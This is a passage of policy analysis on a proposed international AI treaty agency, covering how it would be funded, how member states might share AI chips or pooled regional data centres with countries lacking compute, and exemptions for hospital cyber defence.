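Belfield's proposed international agency would have two tasks, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would monitor compliance and promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also provides for helping members use safe AI. But voluntary contributions would fund that help, while assessed contributions would fund the agency's regular budget. Donors could stop paying at any time, and recipients would still have to meet their duties under the treaty. Assessed contributions would be more reliable, though the OPCW's budget crisis shows that governments do not always pay those either.

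Training officials and drafting laws would remove practical obstacles to joining, but would not give a member's companies any computing power. To provide some, members could reserve a share of new chips. For example, 1% of the computing power Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 would be 230,000 H100-equivalents. If the 150 or so states with very few AI chips shared them equally, each would receive about 1,500. At the rates assumed in earlier examples, that is enough to run AI agents for roughly 260,000 office workers. It is also enough to train GPT-4 again in a little over a year, so the chips would need the same monitoring as anyone else's.

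A single year's allocation of those chips would cost about $7 billion at 2025 prices, before buildings and electricity. That is dozens of times the OPCW's annual budget, and many recipients could not power or maintain the machines. Members could offer time on existing data centres more cheaply, but recipients might not trust the offer, since the host government could cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski note that European governments paid for their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although the American one was free, because Washington could deny them the signal in a crisis. They suggest that small states pool resources regionally. A shared centre in Nairobi or São Paulo, under treaty inspection, would be cheaper than 150 national ones and harder for a distant supplier to switch off.

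Cyber defence needs separate treatment because even a non-party's hospitals have a strong claim to protection. Members could let these hospitals use hosted models that check software for flaws, and the developer could close any misused account. Such models can also help attackers, so for the riskiest work members might share the repairs but not the model. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before anyone could exploit it, and the repair was available to all users worldwide.

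Such exemptions reduce what a state loses by staying out, so members may resist them. But the effect could be modest. In the earlier example of a state building an AI industry on imported chips, the state would lose 85.5 if excluded and 30 if it joined. If exemptions for health and cyber defence preserved a quarter of the 85.5, the state would still lose about 64 by staying out, so it would still join.
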